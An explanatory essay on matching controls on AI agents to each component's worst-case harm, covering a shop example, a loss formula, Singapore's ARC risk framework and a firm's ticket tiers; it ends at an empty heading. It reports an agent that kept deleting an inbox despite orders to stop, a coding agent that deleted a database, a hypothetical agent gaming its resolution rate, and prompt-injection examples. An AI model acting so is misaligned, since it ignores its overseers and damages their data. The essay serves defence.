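# Matching controls on AI agents to the worst action each component can take

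## What an AI agent is made of and how controls are matched to harm

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and using other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can look up an order, pay a refund, write to the customer and check that the payment went through, without a person directing the steps in between. Companies use agents in programming, customer service, sales and finance.

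Because AI agents take actions, their errors affect bank accounts, databases and other people's inboxes. Most agents also combine parts with different risks, such as one that reads help pages and one that moves money. To match controls to risk, an organisation splits the agent into its parts, identifies the worst thing each part could do, and reserves the strictest controls for the parts that could do the most harm.

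### The loop

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model assembles a block of text: standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier work and the results so far. The model reads this text and produces more text. The new text may be an ordinary reply, which the software shows to the user, or a request to use a tool, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and details such as an order number and an amount. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the block of text, which the model rereads before proposing the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists common ways for the loop to end: the model replies without requesting a tool, something fails, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns.

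The model does not act on the outside world directly in this loop. It writes a request, and ordinary software, which people can program to refuse, carries it out. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) calls this software the "harness" and asks under what conditions a proposed action may become an external one. Most of the controls below set those conditions.

Long runs need more care than short ones. Liu calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, every step succeeds in only about 37% of 100-step runs and less than 1% of 500-step runs. Agents that notice and repair failed steps do better. But a repair is also an action, and Liu describes how an agent can respond to a routine error with a fix, then try to correct that fix, and end by proposing to reset the whole machine.

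### The components

Developers divide agents into different parts. OpenAI lists the model, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists the model, the harness (which includes the instructions), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its AI security framework, also separates out memory and retrieved documents. This finer division is more useful here because a component is any part that someone can describe and control separately.

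**The model** only produces text. In an example from Anthropic, a model without tools can read a travel receipt but cannot file it. The worst a model can do therefore depends on what its output reaches. A model connected to nothing can mislead whoever reads its output, while the same model connected to a payment system can cause a payment. A better model is less likely to make a bad request, but a bad request could still do the same things.

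**The instructions** are text too, and they influence what the model does but don't guarantee that it will comply. An instruction that forbids refunds above $50 makes a larger refund less likely, while a payment system that rejects any amount above $50 prevents it.

**Memory** keeps notes from one session to the next. It takes no actions itself, but a false note can affect every later case. Google warns that malicious data stored in memory can lead to persistent attacks, and that information can leak between users if developers don't isolate each user's memory.

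**Data sources** are the tickets, records, documents and web pages that the agent reads. Reading doesn't change them, but they can contain text from strangers that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

**Tools** connect the agent to other systems. OpenAI distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. Each action tool gives the agent a write path, a way to change something outside itself.

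**The place where code runs** is the most open-ended component. Unlike a refund tool, which only issues refunds, it lets an agent do anything a program can do with the files, network connections and passwords within reach. Developers therefore often confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to all three.

### Four steps from components to controls

The method itself is short:

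1. List the components and what each can read, change or send.
2. State the worst-case action of each: the most harmful thing it could do or cause with that access, whatever its purpose.
3. Rank the components by that harm.
4. Place a control at each boundary, meaning each point where data or a request passes from one component to another, and make it as strict as the harm behind it warrants.

The first step is hard because many organisations do not know everything their agents can reach. The second step considers only what a component could do "with that access", because otherwise someone could imagine a way for any component to cause a catastrophe, and every component would rank at the top. A tool that can only read the shop's opening hours can do little harm, however cleverly someone attacks it. Access is also easier to establish than likelihood, because a developer can look up a tool's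 permissions but can only estimate how often a model will misuse them. Likelihood still matters when the organisation decides how much to spend on a control.

OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on whether it can write or only read, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Liu adds two factors, the sensitivity of the data and whether the public deals with the agent directly. Reversibility includes whether someone can undo the action, how fast and at what cost. In OpenAI's scheme, the rating then triggers an automatic response, such as pausing for a further check or handing over to a person.

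The fourth step begins with removing access, because a component needs no control on an action it cannot take. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They also advised designers to start from no access and grant permissions one by one. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and soon draws a complaint, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

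Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which has one job. An agent's job changes with every request, so access that covers any request must be very broad. Google therefore treats least privilege as the upper limit on an agent's permissions and recommends narrowing them further to fit each request.

### A shop's customer-support agent

For example, a shop with orders of up to $4,000 might have a support agent that reads tickets and customer records, issues refunds, sends email, and writes and runs code to produce sales reports. The table ranks the agent's components from most to least harmful and gives each a control.

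| Component | Worst-case action | Reversibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code environment | Copies the customer database to an outside server, or deletes it | Copying: none. Deletion: only from a backup | Sandbox without network access; read-only copy of the sales data, without names |
| Email tool | Sends customers' data to strangers, or a false promise to every customer | None after delivery | Only the address on the ticket's account; hourly limit; human approval for bulk mail |
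| Refund tool | Pays out the full value of one order after another | Partial and slow | $50 cap; hourly limit; human approval above the cap |
| Customer records (read-only) | Supply the data that email or code then leaks | None after a leak | Access only to the record of the customer on the ticket |
| Memory | Keeps a false note that affects later cases | Easy for the note, harder for its effects | Log of every change; separate memory for each customer |
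| Tickets | Carry a stranger's instructions to the model | Depends on the tool that acts on them | No sensitive action on the word of a ticket alone |
| Instructions | A bad edit loosens the agent's behaviour in every case | Easy: restore the earlier version | Review of every edit; version history |
| Model | Proposes any of the actions above | Full, until a tool carries out the proposal | Tests before use; a check outside the model on every request |

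Parts of this order are debatable. A shop with 200 customers and very expensive goods might well put refunds first. A component's worst case includes what it can cause through other components, which a quick rating of the customer records would miss. The records are read-only, which points to low risk on OpenAI's first factor, but the same agent can send email, so a record the model has read can leave the shop in the next message.

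The ranking also describes the agent before any controls are in place. Once the code environment has no network access and holds only an anonymous copy of the sales data, the worst it can do is produce a wrong report, and email moves to the top of the ranking.

### Putting a number on the worst case

For actions that involve money, the shop can calculate how bad things could get:

**loss = largest amount per action × actions per hour × hours until noticed**

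Suppose the payment system accepts at most 100 refunds an hour and staff would need two hours to notice a problem. With a $50 cap on each refund, the loss is at most $50 × 100 × 2, or $10,000. With no cap and orders of up to $4,000, the loss could reach $4,000 × 100 × 2, or $800,000. The model, instructions and staff are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the cap, which is one line in the payment software.

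The shop can also reduce the other two factors. A limit of 10 refunds an hour, with no cap, lowers the $800,000 to $80,000. An alarm that cuts the two hours to 15 minutes lowers it to $100,000 on its own, or to $1,250 with the $50 cap.

The formula assumes that software enforces the hourly figure as a limit, because an agent that normally makes 100 refunds an hour may be able to make thousands. It also assumes that the agent is stopped as soon as someone notices the problem. Liu cites an incident in which an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. A dependable off switch therefore withdraws the tool's access instead of relying on the model to obey a message. The formula is of little use for leaks, because a single action can release the whole customer database. Limiting how many records one request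 can return is more useful in that case.

Each factor corresponds to a type of control. Preventive controls (caps, hourly limits, narrow permissions and approval by a person) apply before the agent acts and reduce the first two factors. Detective controls, such as logs and alarms, reduce the third. Recovery controls, such as backups and procedures for reclaiming payments, undo part of the loss afterwards.

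Whether a check prevents harm or only detects it depends on when the check finishes. By default, the checks in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents run at the same time as the agent and raise an error when they find a violation. That is good enough for a draft reply that nobody has seen yet. If an email has already gone out by the time the check finishes, the check has only detected the problem. For irreversible actions, the software therefore has to wait for the result before acting, and the controls have to rely mainly on prevention.

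Recovery also needs planning in advance. Suppose the connection fails after a refund goes through but before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees no result and tries again, so the customer gets the money twice. Liu recommends tools that can repeat a request without repeating its effect, which the shop could achieve by giving every refund a unique number and ignoring repeat requests with the same number. His test for the whole system is to interrupt a task halfway through. Afterwards the agent should not repeat destructive actions, lose track of what it has done or carry on without fresh authorisation.

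Even with the cap, the shop could lose $10,000. This is its residual risk, meaning what remains after controls, and someone has to decide whether the shop can bear it. Liu wants an organisation that leaves out a control to document the omission as an accepted risk. A written record at least shows that someone considered the possible $10,000 loss and accepted it.

### Why the same control everywhere fails

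An organisation could skip the ranking and either have a person approve every action or require no approvals and trust its staff to be careful. *Proportional Governance*, a chapter of an online handbook on designing agents, describes both habits. Organisations that have had an incident add committees and long approval chains, and their teams find ways around them. Organisations that have not had one rely on informal guidelines until their first serious failure. The chapter gives no data for this, but two studies by Anthropic are relevant to the first habit.

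Dangerous actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which the paper treats as an upper bound. The sample covers only one company's models, nearly half of it is software engineering, and Claude could not tell real actions from tests. Even if the true share of irreversible actions were several times higher, a person who approved every action would spend nearly all their time on actions that could be undone.

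The other study tests that person's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone are unlikely to explain the decline, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

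Requiring approval for every action thus slows harmless work and protects poorly against the few actions that could do serious harm. If the shop's staff caught bad refunds no more often than the testers caught bad commands, approval without a cap would still let through about $690,000 of the $800,000. Staff might do better with refunds than the testers did with shell commands, but the cap limits the loss however many bad refunds they catch.

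Developers and governments disagree about where approval should begin. Google recommends it for any action that alters a user's data or acts on the user's behalf, which in the shop would include a $12 refund. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance written with international partners, recommends combining human oversight with strict limits on privileges and starting with low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies also call for human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent deletes critical records. OpenAI similarly recommends approval for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments, at least until the agent has proved reliable. Under that approach, the shop's staff would be asked to approve only refunds above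 $50 and bulk emails, and would have time to read them.

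## Singapore's ARC framework: ranking agents by what they can do

One careful person could rank the components of the shop's agent in an afternoon, but a government has far more systems to assess. GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's public sector, says in *AI agents explained* (2026) that just one of its products supports more than 100 chatbots in over 60 government agencies. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that assessing every agent in depth is unsustainable in the long run. They propose the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which is based on a shared list of risks. Each team selects the risks that apply to its agent, scores them, and adopts the controls listed for those that score high enough.

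Unlike the method described so far, ARC sorts agents by capability, meaning a kind of action an agent can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments, whichever tool it uses. It also weighs each harm by its likelihood, whereas a worst-case ranking depends only on how bad the harm could be. Sorting by capability works well as long as controls are still applied to particular tools. Weighing by likelihood is riskier because it can remove the worst harms from the list.

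### How a risk gets into the register

Khoo and colleagues trace every risk to one of three sources. **Components** are the model, the tools, the instructions and the memory. **Design** covers how several agents work together, which of them may access what, and how well people can monitor them. **Capabilities** are 13 kinds of action in three groups:

- *Cognitive:* planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools.
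- *Interaction:* conversation, handling images and sound, official communication, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, using other software interfaces.
- *Operational:* running code, managing files and data, managing computer systems.

Every agent has components and a design, so the 18 risks from those two sources apply to all agents. Another 28 risks are each tied to a capability and apply only to agents that have it. The shop's agent would have the business transaction risks because of its refund tool, the official communication risks because of email, and the code execution risks because of its sales reports.

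The framework also covers three failure modes, which GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* illustrates with cases that could happen in the shop. In an *agent failure*, the agent makes a mistake. For example, a customer-service agent refunds every complaint without checking because that raises its resolution rate. In *external manipulation*, an attacker tricks the agent, for example by sending an email with hidden instructions to forward the last 30 days of mail to an outside address. In a *tool or resource malfunction*, the surrounding software breaks or an attacker takes it over. For example, a payment tool relies on a login service that accepts forged credentials, and the agent approves fraudulent payments. The shop's $50 cap would limit the loss from both the unchecked refunds and the forged credentials, even though their causes are different.

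The last element is the hazard, or the kind of damage that results. ARC has four security hazards (to data, applications, infrastructure and access rights) and five safety hazards, which range from inappropriate content to crime. A line in the risk register, the organisation's reference list, combines a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard:

| Risk | Source | Failure mode | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
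| Overwhelming a database with poor or repeated queries | Capability: managing files and data | Agent failure | Application, infrastructure |
| Prompt injection through malicious websites | Capability: internet search | External manipulation | All |
| Tools that don't properly check identity or permissions before a privileged action | Component: tools | Tool malfunction | Access rights |

Twenty possible sources, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations, even if each entry names only one hazard. The published register has 46 entries. Many combinations make no sense. Instructions, for example, cannot malfunction the way a tool can. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the list short and credible but tends to exclude harms that nobody has yet seen or studied.

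GovTech leaves two ways around that filter. Its page *Controls for agentic systems* allows entries for novel risks with no known control. Its guide *For AI Developers* tells teams to look for missing risks by asking what the worst scenario would be if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. ARC therefore uses the worst case to find risks but ranks them by a different method.

### Capabilities or tools

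The main argument for sorting by capability is that rules written for individual tools work poorly. Many tools do the same thing. Khoo and colleagues name four products that let an agent search the web, and if an organisation wrote rules for only one of them, a team that switched to another would have no rules to follow. A single tool can also do several things. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers agents a connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. An agent can use that connection to read proposed changes to a program or to make changes itself, so a single rating would be too strict for reading or too lax for writing. New tools also appear constantly, so rules for each one would soon be out of date.

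Khoo and colleagues add that capabilities make sense to people without technical training. A manager who has never heard of MCP can still judge what it would mean for an agent to make payments unsupervised.

The case for tool-level control is that software can reject a request to a payment system or limit what a credential permits, but it has no single switch for "business transactions". ARC's controls follow this pattern. One applies least privilege to access tokens, the digital keys that an agent presents to a tool. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the company's catalogue copy of the register, gives the example of a token that lets an agent read an inventory instead of one that grants all administrator rights. Another control allows only MCP servers with robust authentication. Although these rules apply to particular tools and keys, Khoo and colleagues warn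 against prescribing controls for every tool.

GovTech's definition of a capability reduces the conflict. According to *Introducing the ARC Framework*, an agent has a capability only when it has both the action and the tool or resource that makes that action possible. An agent with access to a command line but no permission to execute commands lacks the capability to run code. An organisation can therefore remove a capability by removing a permission at the tool.

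A harder problem is that each capability covers a wide range of harm. "Managing files and data" includes both reading a spreadsheet and deleting a database. In its guide for developers, GovTech assesses a fact-checking system that its own staff built. One of the system's six agents searches an internal knowledge base, and because ARC assigns capabilities to the system as a whole, that agent gives the entire system the capability to manage files and data. GovTech still gives the risk of deleted files the lowest possible score, because the system has no write access. The fact checker would get the same capability label as an agent that can wipe a customer database, and only the permissions on their tools distinguish the two.

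For the same reason, counting capabilities is a poor way to rank agents. Khoo and colleagues write that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. That qualification is important because an agent that can converse, plan, search and describe pictures has four capabilities but may be able to do little damage. The shop's code environment is only one capability, but until the shop restricts it, it can do more harm than everything else on the list.

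So a team can use capabilities to decide which risks to consider, but it has to settle them at the level of tools and credentials. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* shows how to make the general control "Require human approval before executing high-impact actions" more specific. In a company that uses the messaging service Slack, this might become a manager's approval for any transaction above $1,000 or any change to more than 100 records, with a director's approval above $10,000. Software can enforce that rule, but the team still needs to check it against the tool behind it. In the shop, a $1,000 approval limit with no other cap would let an agent pay out $999 a hundred times an hour, or $199,800 in two hours, without requesting approval.

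### Scores, thresholds and levels of control

Once a team has its list of risks, it scores each one from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. GovTech's guide for governance teams defines the points as follows, and advises each organisation to adjust them:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, or criminal liability | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
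| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; has happened in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; may take insider knowledge or a capable attacker |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare; may take several undiscovered software flaws at once |

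The shop's refund tool shows how controls change an impact score. Without a cap, the possible loss is $800,000, which rates a 4. The $50 cap reduces the possible loss to $10,000, at the very bottom of the range for a 3, and adding the 15-minute alarm lowers the score to a 2. These scores don't depend on how likely the model is to misbehave.

Khoo and colleagues say impact also depends on the field of work, the agent's purpose, the sensitivity of its data and the importance of the system it belongs to. For example, an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document.

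The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, a minimum score on each scale. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant", and the team must address it with controls from the register. An organisation that tolerates more risk can set the threshold higher and have fewer risks to manage.

The controls come in three levels. Teams must adopt *cardinal* controls (level 0) exactly as written, and should adopt *standard* controls (level 1) or adapt them sensibly. *Best practice* controls (level 2) are recommended for high-risk systems. A control's level is the same for every agent. Cardinal controls include running an agent's code only in an isolated environment, with network access blocked by default, and keeping recoverable versions of stored files. Standard controls include withholding write access unless an agent strictly needs it and requiring human approval before an agent makes destructive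 changes to data. The framework is therefore stricter about recovering deleted data than about preventing deletion, which is defensible only when a backup can restore everything.

### A research assistant and an app builder

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. One of them, "Researcher", takes a question, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, conversation and internet search. The risks from these capabilities and from its components and design total 38. Its hypothetical company sets the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

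Prompt injection through a malicious website passes easily. It scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it in real cases and need no access to the system. In all, ten risks pass, and the team has to adopt or adapt their 17 controls.

"Vibe Coder" builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It writes the code, runs it, shows the user a preview and then installs the app in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live service. It has seven capabilities, including code execution and system management, and 48 applicable risks. With a threshold of 3 on both scales, 25 of those risks are relevant and therefore need controls. That is about half, compared with about a quarter for the research assistant.

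These totals do not match the register printed with the paper. The 48 applicable risks exceed the register's 46 entries, and two of the ten relevant risks for the research assistant have numbers that are not in it. Matching the printed entries to the two agents gives 28 applicable risks for the research assistant and 37 for the app builder. The paper's appendix also scores 28 entries for the research assistant and marks nine as relevant, but only three of those nine are among the ten in the main text. The main text probably relies on an earlier register. The appendix is the better source because it gives a reason for each score.

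The research assistant's nine relevant risks suit an agent that can only search and write. They include invented facts, unreliable websites, unqualified advice and errors that one agent passes to the next. Risks involving permissions mostly score 1 or 2, since the assistant has no restricted resources to misuse. ARC and a worst-case ranking would largely agree on this agent.

Khoo and colleagues attribute the app builder's longer list partly to its lower threshold. The app builder's additional capabilities clearly lengthen the list. The lower threshold plausibly does too, but their data do not show by how much. Lowering the research assistant's likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 would not change which nine risks the appendix marks as relevant. For the app builder, they publish only one full score, for deleting or overwriting data. That risk has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, so it would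 also have passed the research assistant's stricter threshold.

### When a rare catastrophe drops out

If a risk must meet the threshold on both scales, a low likelihood score can rule it out no matter how high its impact. Suppose the shop gives the theft of its whole customer database a 5 for impact and a 2 for likelihood. With a threshold of 3 on both scales, the risk is not relevant, and the shop need not take measures specifically against it. The same event put the code environment at the top of the table in the worst-case ranking.

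The app builder comes close to this problem. Khoo and colleagues give data deletion a likelihood of 4, citing the case of Replit, a coding service whose agent deleted a company's database. But they also describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced", which sounds more like a 2 or a 3 on GovTech's scale. A 2 would have removed the risk from the list. The impact is only 3 because the app never leaves the staging environment, but a likelihood of 2 would remove the risk even if the agent worked on a live database and the impact rose to 5. One assessor's view of what counts as rare would therefore decide whether the framework required any protection against deletion.

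The appendix contains real instances of risks that fail on likelihood alone, though none is catastrophic. Four risks for the research assistant have an impact of 3, enough to pass, and then drop out:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Reason for the low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised model | 3 | 1 | The team uses verified models from trusted providers |
| Poisoned memory | 3 | 1 | Only an authorised owner can update the memory, and most tasks take a single turn |
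| Plans that fail the user's needs | 3 | 2 | Rare outside highly specialised topics |
| Copyrighted content | 3 | 2 | Nobody has demonstrated it for agents that summarise several web pages |

Every risk with an impact of 4 or 5 stays on the list. The reasons for the two lowest scores are more troubling than the omissions, because they describe controls that are already in place. The compromised model scores 1 because the team uses trusted providers. That score puts the risk below the threshold, which also removes the register's requirement to use trusted providers, since it is attached only to that risk. If a new manager later switched to a cheaper model from an unknown developer, nothing in the team's list of required controls would rule it out.

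That control is cardinal, so a strict reader might insist on it regardless. But the worked example counts only the controls attached to relevant risks. A safer procedure would score every risk before any controls are applied, as in the shop's table, and again afterwards to find the residual risk.

GovTech's guidance partly addresses the problem of rare catastrophes. It offers three sample thresholds, two of which keep the gravest risks whatever their likelihood. The developers' guide uses yet another rule for the fact checker: it multiplies the two scores and keeps a risk if the product is above 9. The rules give very different results for the same risks:

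| Rule | Impact 5, likelihood 1 | Impact 5, likelihood 2 | Impact 4, likelihood 2 | Impact 2, likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderate": at least 3 on both scales | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Product above 9 | Drops | Stays | Drops | Stays |
| "Conservative": at least 3 on both, or impact of 4 or more | Stays | Stays | Stays | Drops |
| "Aggressive": impact of at least 4 and likelihood of at least 3, or impact of 5 | Stays | Stays | Drops | Drops |
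| Pure worst case: impact of 4 or more | Stays | Stays | Stays | Drops |

GovTech suggests the aggressive rule for start-ups and internal tools, where speed matters most, and the moderate rule for online shops, software services and professional firms. Yet the moderate rule can drop catastrophic risks, while the aggressive rule keeps them all in scope. The shop with the customer database would therefore have less protection against a rare disaster than a start-up that has chosen to accept more risk. This looks more like an oversight than a policy, and adding "or impact of 5" to the moderate rule would fix it.

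Multiplying impact by likelihood has a different flaw. An impact of 5 with a likelihood of 2 scores 10, and so does an impact of 2 with a likelihood of 5. On GovTech's scale, the first is an unlikely loss of more than $1 million and the second is an almost certain loss of less than $10,000. Their expected costs are equal only if the smaller loss is more than 100 times as likely as the larger one, which nobody can check because the scale gives no probabilities. From level 2 up, each step in impact multiplies the money at stake by about ten, but going from 4 to 5 raises the score by only a quarter.

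Likelihood is also hard to estimate when someone is attacking the system. An attack that requires several undiscovered flaws scores 1 today but may score 4 or 5 once somebody publishes working instructions. The harm an agent can do with its access changes only when the organisation changes that access or what it reaches.

A serious argument for weighing likelihood is that almost any agent that can run code, use the internet and manage files could cause a disaster in some scenario. A rule based only on the worst case would therefore put nearly every capable agent in the top class. An organisation could then no longer use the classes to decide where to direct its money and reviewers. It would be back to applying the same heavy controls everywhere, even though an app builder confined to a test area does not need the same controls as an agent that pays salaries.

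The reply is weaker if the worst case is limited to what the agent can actually access, since confining the app builder to a test area already lowers its impact score. The two complete assessments GovTech has published do not show large numbers of top-class risks. A rule that ignored likelihood and kept every impact of 4 or more would retain eight of the research assistant's 28 entries, one fewer than the paper's threshold retains. For the fact checker, it would retain six of 35 risks, the same six that GovTech kept.

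Both of those agents mainly read and write text, and every risk in their assessments with an impact of 4 or 5 also has a likelihood of 4 or 5. The assessments therefore include no severe but unlikely events. An agent that can make live payments and manage systems would probably have many, so a pure worst-case rule could produce a long list of risks. Some agents do belong in the top class, though, and a long list is a reason to cut their access before adding controls.

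The conservative rule is the best of GovTech's options for any agent that can change something outside itself. It keeps every severe harm on the list and filters the rest by likelihood. In both published assessments, the rule would have added no risks to the list.

### What evidence there is

Nobody has yet shown that agents assessed with ARC cause less harm than others. Khoo and colleagues state in a comparison with other frameworks that ARC has not been evaluated empirically, and they leave validating its risks and controls to future work. They repeat this in the version they published at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The fact checker is a real system, but GovTech's account of it ends with the remaining risks and plans for managing them, such as small pilots with subject experts, and does not report how the system performed afterwards.

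The closest thing to a test of the framework is a small pilot of a tool that automates its paperwork. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes the tool, a web application that takes a description of an agent or a link to its code. Language models then suggest which capabilities the agent has and propose scores with reasons, and the user can correct every step. In the pilot, governance and engineering staff at the researchers' own organisation used the tool on real agents being considered for deployment. They rated its usability at 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy at 4.4, and all of them said it cut assessment time by more than half.

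Those are opinions about convenience and apparent accuracy, from colleagues of the people who built the tool. Foo and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and limited validation. One participant reported that the tool had missed one of his system's capabilities. That is a serious mistake in ARC, because the framework derives risks from capabilities. If an assessor overlooks file and data management, four risks go unscored, including deletion and the exposure of sensitive data. The tool also leaves the user to approve a long series of scores suggested by a language model, a task that the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment did badly.

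GovTech continues to promote ARC in *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), which presents the framework as the agency's practical answer to the risks of agents in government. The agency's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers organisations to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. None of these publications reports how many agents teams have assessed, which controls they adopted or what incidents followed.

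A simple first test would be to have two teams score the same agent separately. The published scores suggest that they might disagree. The fact checker is largely for internal use, yet the assessors gave the risk that it returns unreliable websites an impact of 5, which GovTech's scale reserves for losses above $1 million, major irreversible harm and the like. Their reason is that accuracy is the system's core purpose. That is a sensible concern, but the scale doesn't measure it, and a second team that followed the scale might well have given the risk a 2.

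## Three companies that sort agents and tasks into tiers

ARC has teams score dozens of risks for each agent, and two teams could easily disagree. Some companies use a simpler method, sorting their agents or tasks into a few tiers by possible harm and applying the same controls to everything in a tier. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI describes three such companies: Dayos, which ranks IT requests; MSD, which ranks agents; and the bank OCBC, whose agents prepare decisions that people make. Dayos and OCBC rely on human approval for their riskier work, and MSD counts human oversight when it ranks an agent. Relying on people in this way is a weak point, because those who receive many requests tend to approve them by habit.

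### What makes an agent risky

The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's telecoms and media industries and promotes its digital economy. In version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the agency released in May and updated in June, risk combines impact and likelihood:

| Raises the impact of a failure | Raises its likelihood |
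|---|---|
| A field that tolerates few errors, such as payments | Freedom to choose the steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Access to sensitive data | Complex tasks |
| Access to outside systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Access to outside systems, which could expose the agent to malicious text |
| Permission to change data, or a wide choice of actions | An agent from another company, which is harder to observe and control |
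| Actions that are hard to reverse | Several agents that interact |

IMDA also distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides. The agent's range of actions depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale of human involvement, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, runs from a person approving every action to the agent working alone, possibly with an audit afterwards.

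The range of actions an agent can take determines the worst it can do, while IMDA lists autonomy only as a factor in likelihood. So the shop's cap limits how large a disastrous payment can be, while adding a human approver only makes one less likely.

In its section on technical controls, IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. For example, a company can block a tool or build a required order of steps into the workflow. IMDA warns that prompt instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'", and they also vary from one user to the next.

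One exception is harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules, so IMDA accepts that a model may be the better judge of it. Another is planning, which is hard to restrict. Two of IMDA's three sample controls for planning are prompts, such as asking the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions. A company can still restrict the tools an agent would need to carry out a bad plan.

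### Dayos: ranking tickets

Dayos sells Hero, a platform for agents that automate back-office work such as IT support and accounting. It replaced its own ticketing software with an agent built on Hero. Before the launch, it asked three questions about each type of ticket: how bad would a mistake be, can someone undo the action, and could a person realistically review each step? The answers put each type into one of three tiers:

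| Tier | Share of tickets | Types of ticket | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the categories in the company's accounts, corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Investigates and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it before anything runs |
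| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Tier 3 has the strongest and simplest control. If Dayos gives the agent no credentials for changing security settings, nobody can trick it into changing them.

Tier 1 is more doubtful because an administrator can reverse a password reset in a minute but cannot reverse what someone did with the account in the meantime. Suppose an attacker poses as an employee and asks for a new password. The agent proposes a reset, and the attacker confirms it and can copy files the same afternoon. The next audit could be two weeks away and might not include that ticket, so the hours until noticed in the formula for the shop's losses could be 336 or more. Dayos may verify identities first, but no such step appears in the case study.

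The boundary between tiers is also unclear. Access requests are in Tier 1 and changes to permissions are in Tier 3, yet giving someone access usually means changing a permission. A worst-case ranking would sort these requests by what they give access to, so a request for a meeting-room calendar could stay in Tier 1, while a request for the payroll would move to Tier 3.

The case study also doesn't explain what to do when the three answers conflict. For example, a rude reply to a customer is minor but permanent, while taking the company's website offline is serious but quick to reverse. The safest rule is to set the tier by the worst answer. The question about human review needs particular care, since a company might automate a task precisely because nobody has time to check it. Automating for that reason is reasonable for status enquiries but not for security changes.

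Dayos ranked the types of ticket in advance, but the agent reads each new ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so a misleading ticket could end up in too low a tier. Dayos (2026) states in a press release that controls on its tools block unauthorised requests regardless of the model's reasoning. These controls protect the tiers only if the access the agent uses to reset a password does not also let it change the accounts.

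The share of automated tickets is also uncertain. In a later press release, Dayos (2026) reports that the agent resolves 60% of *Tier 1* tickets by itself. If the company means the same tiers, the agent resolves only about 36% of all tickets.

### MSD: ranking agents

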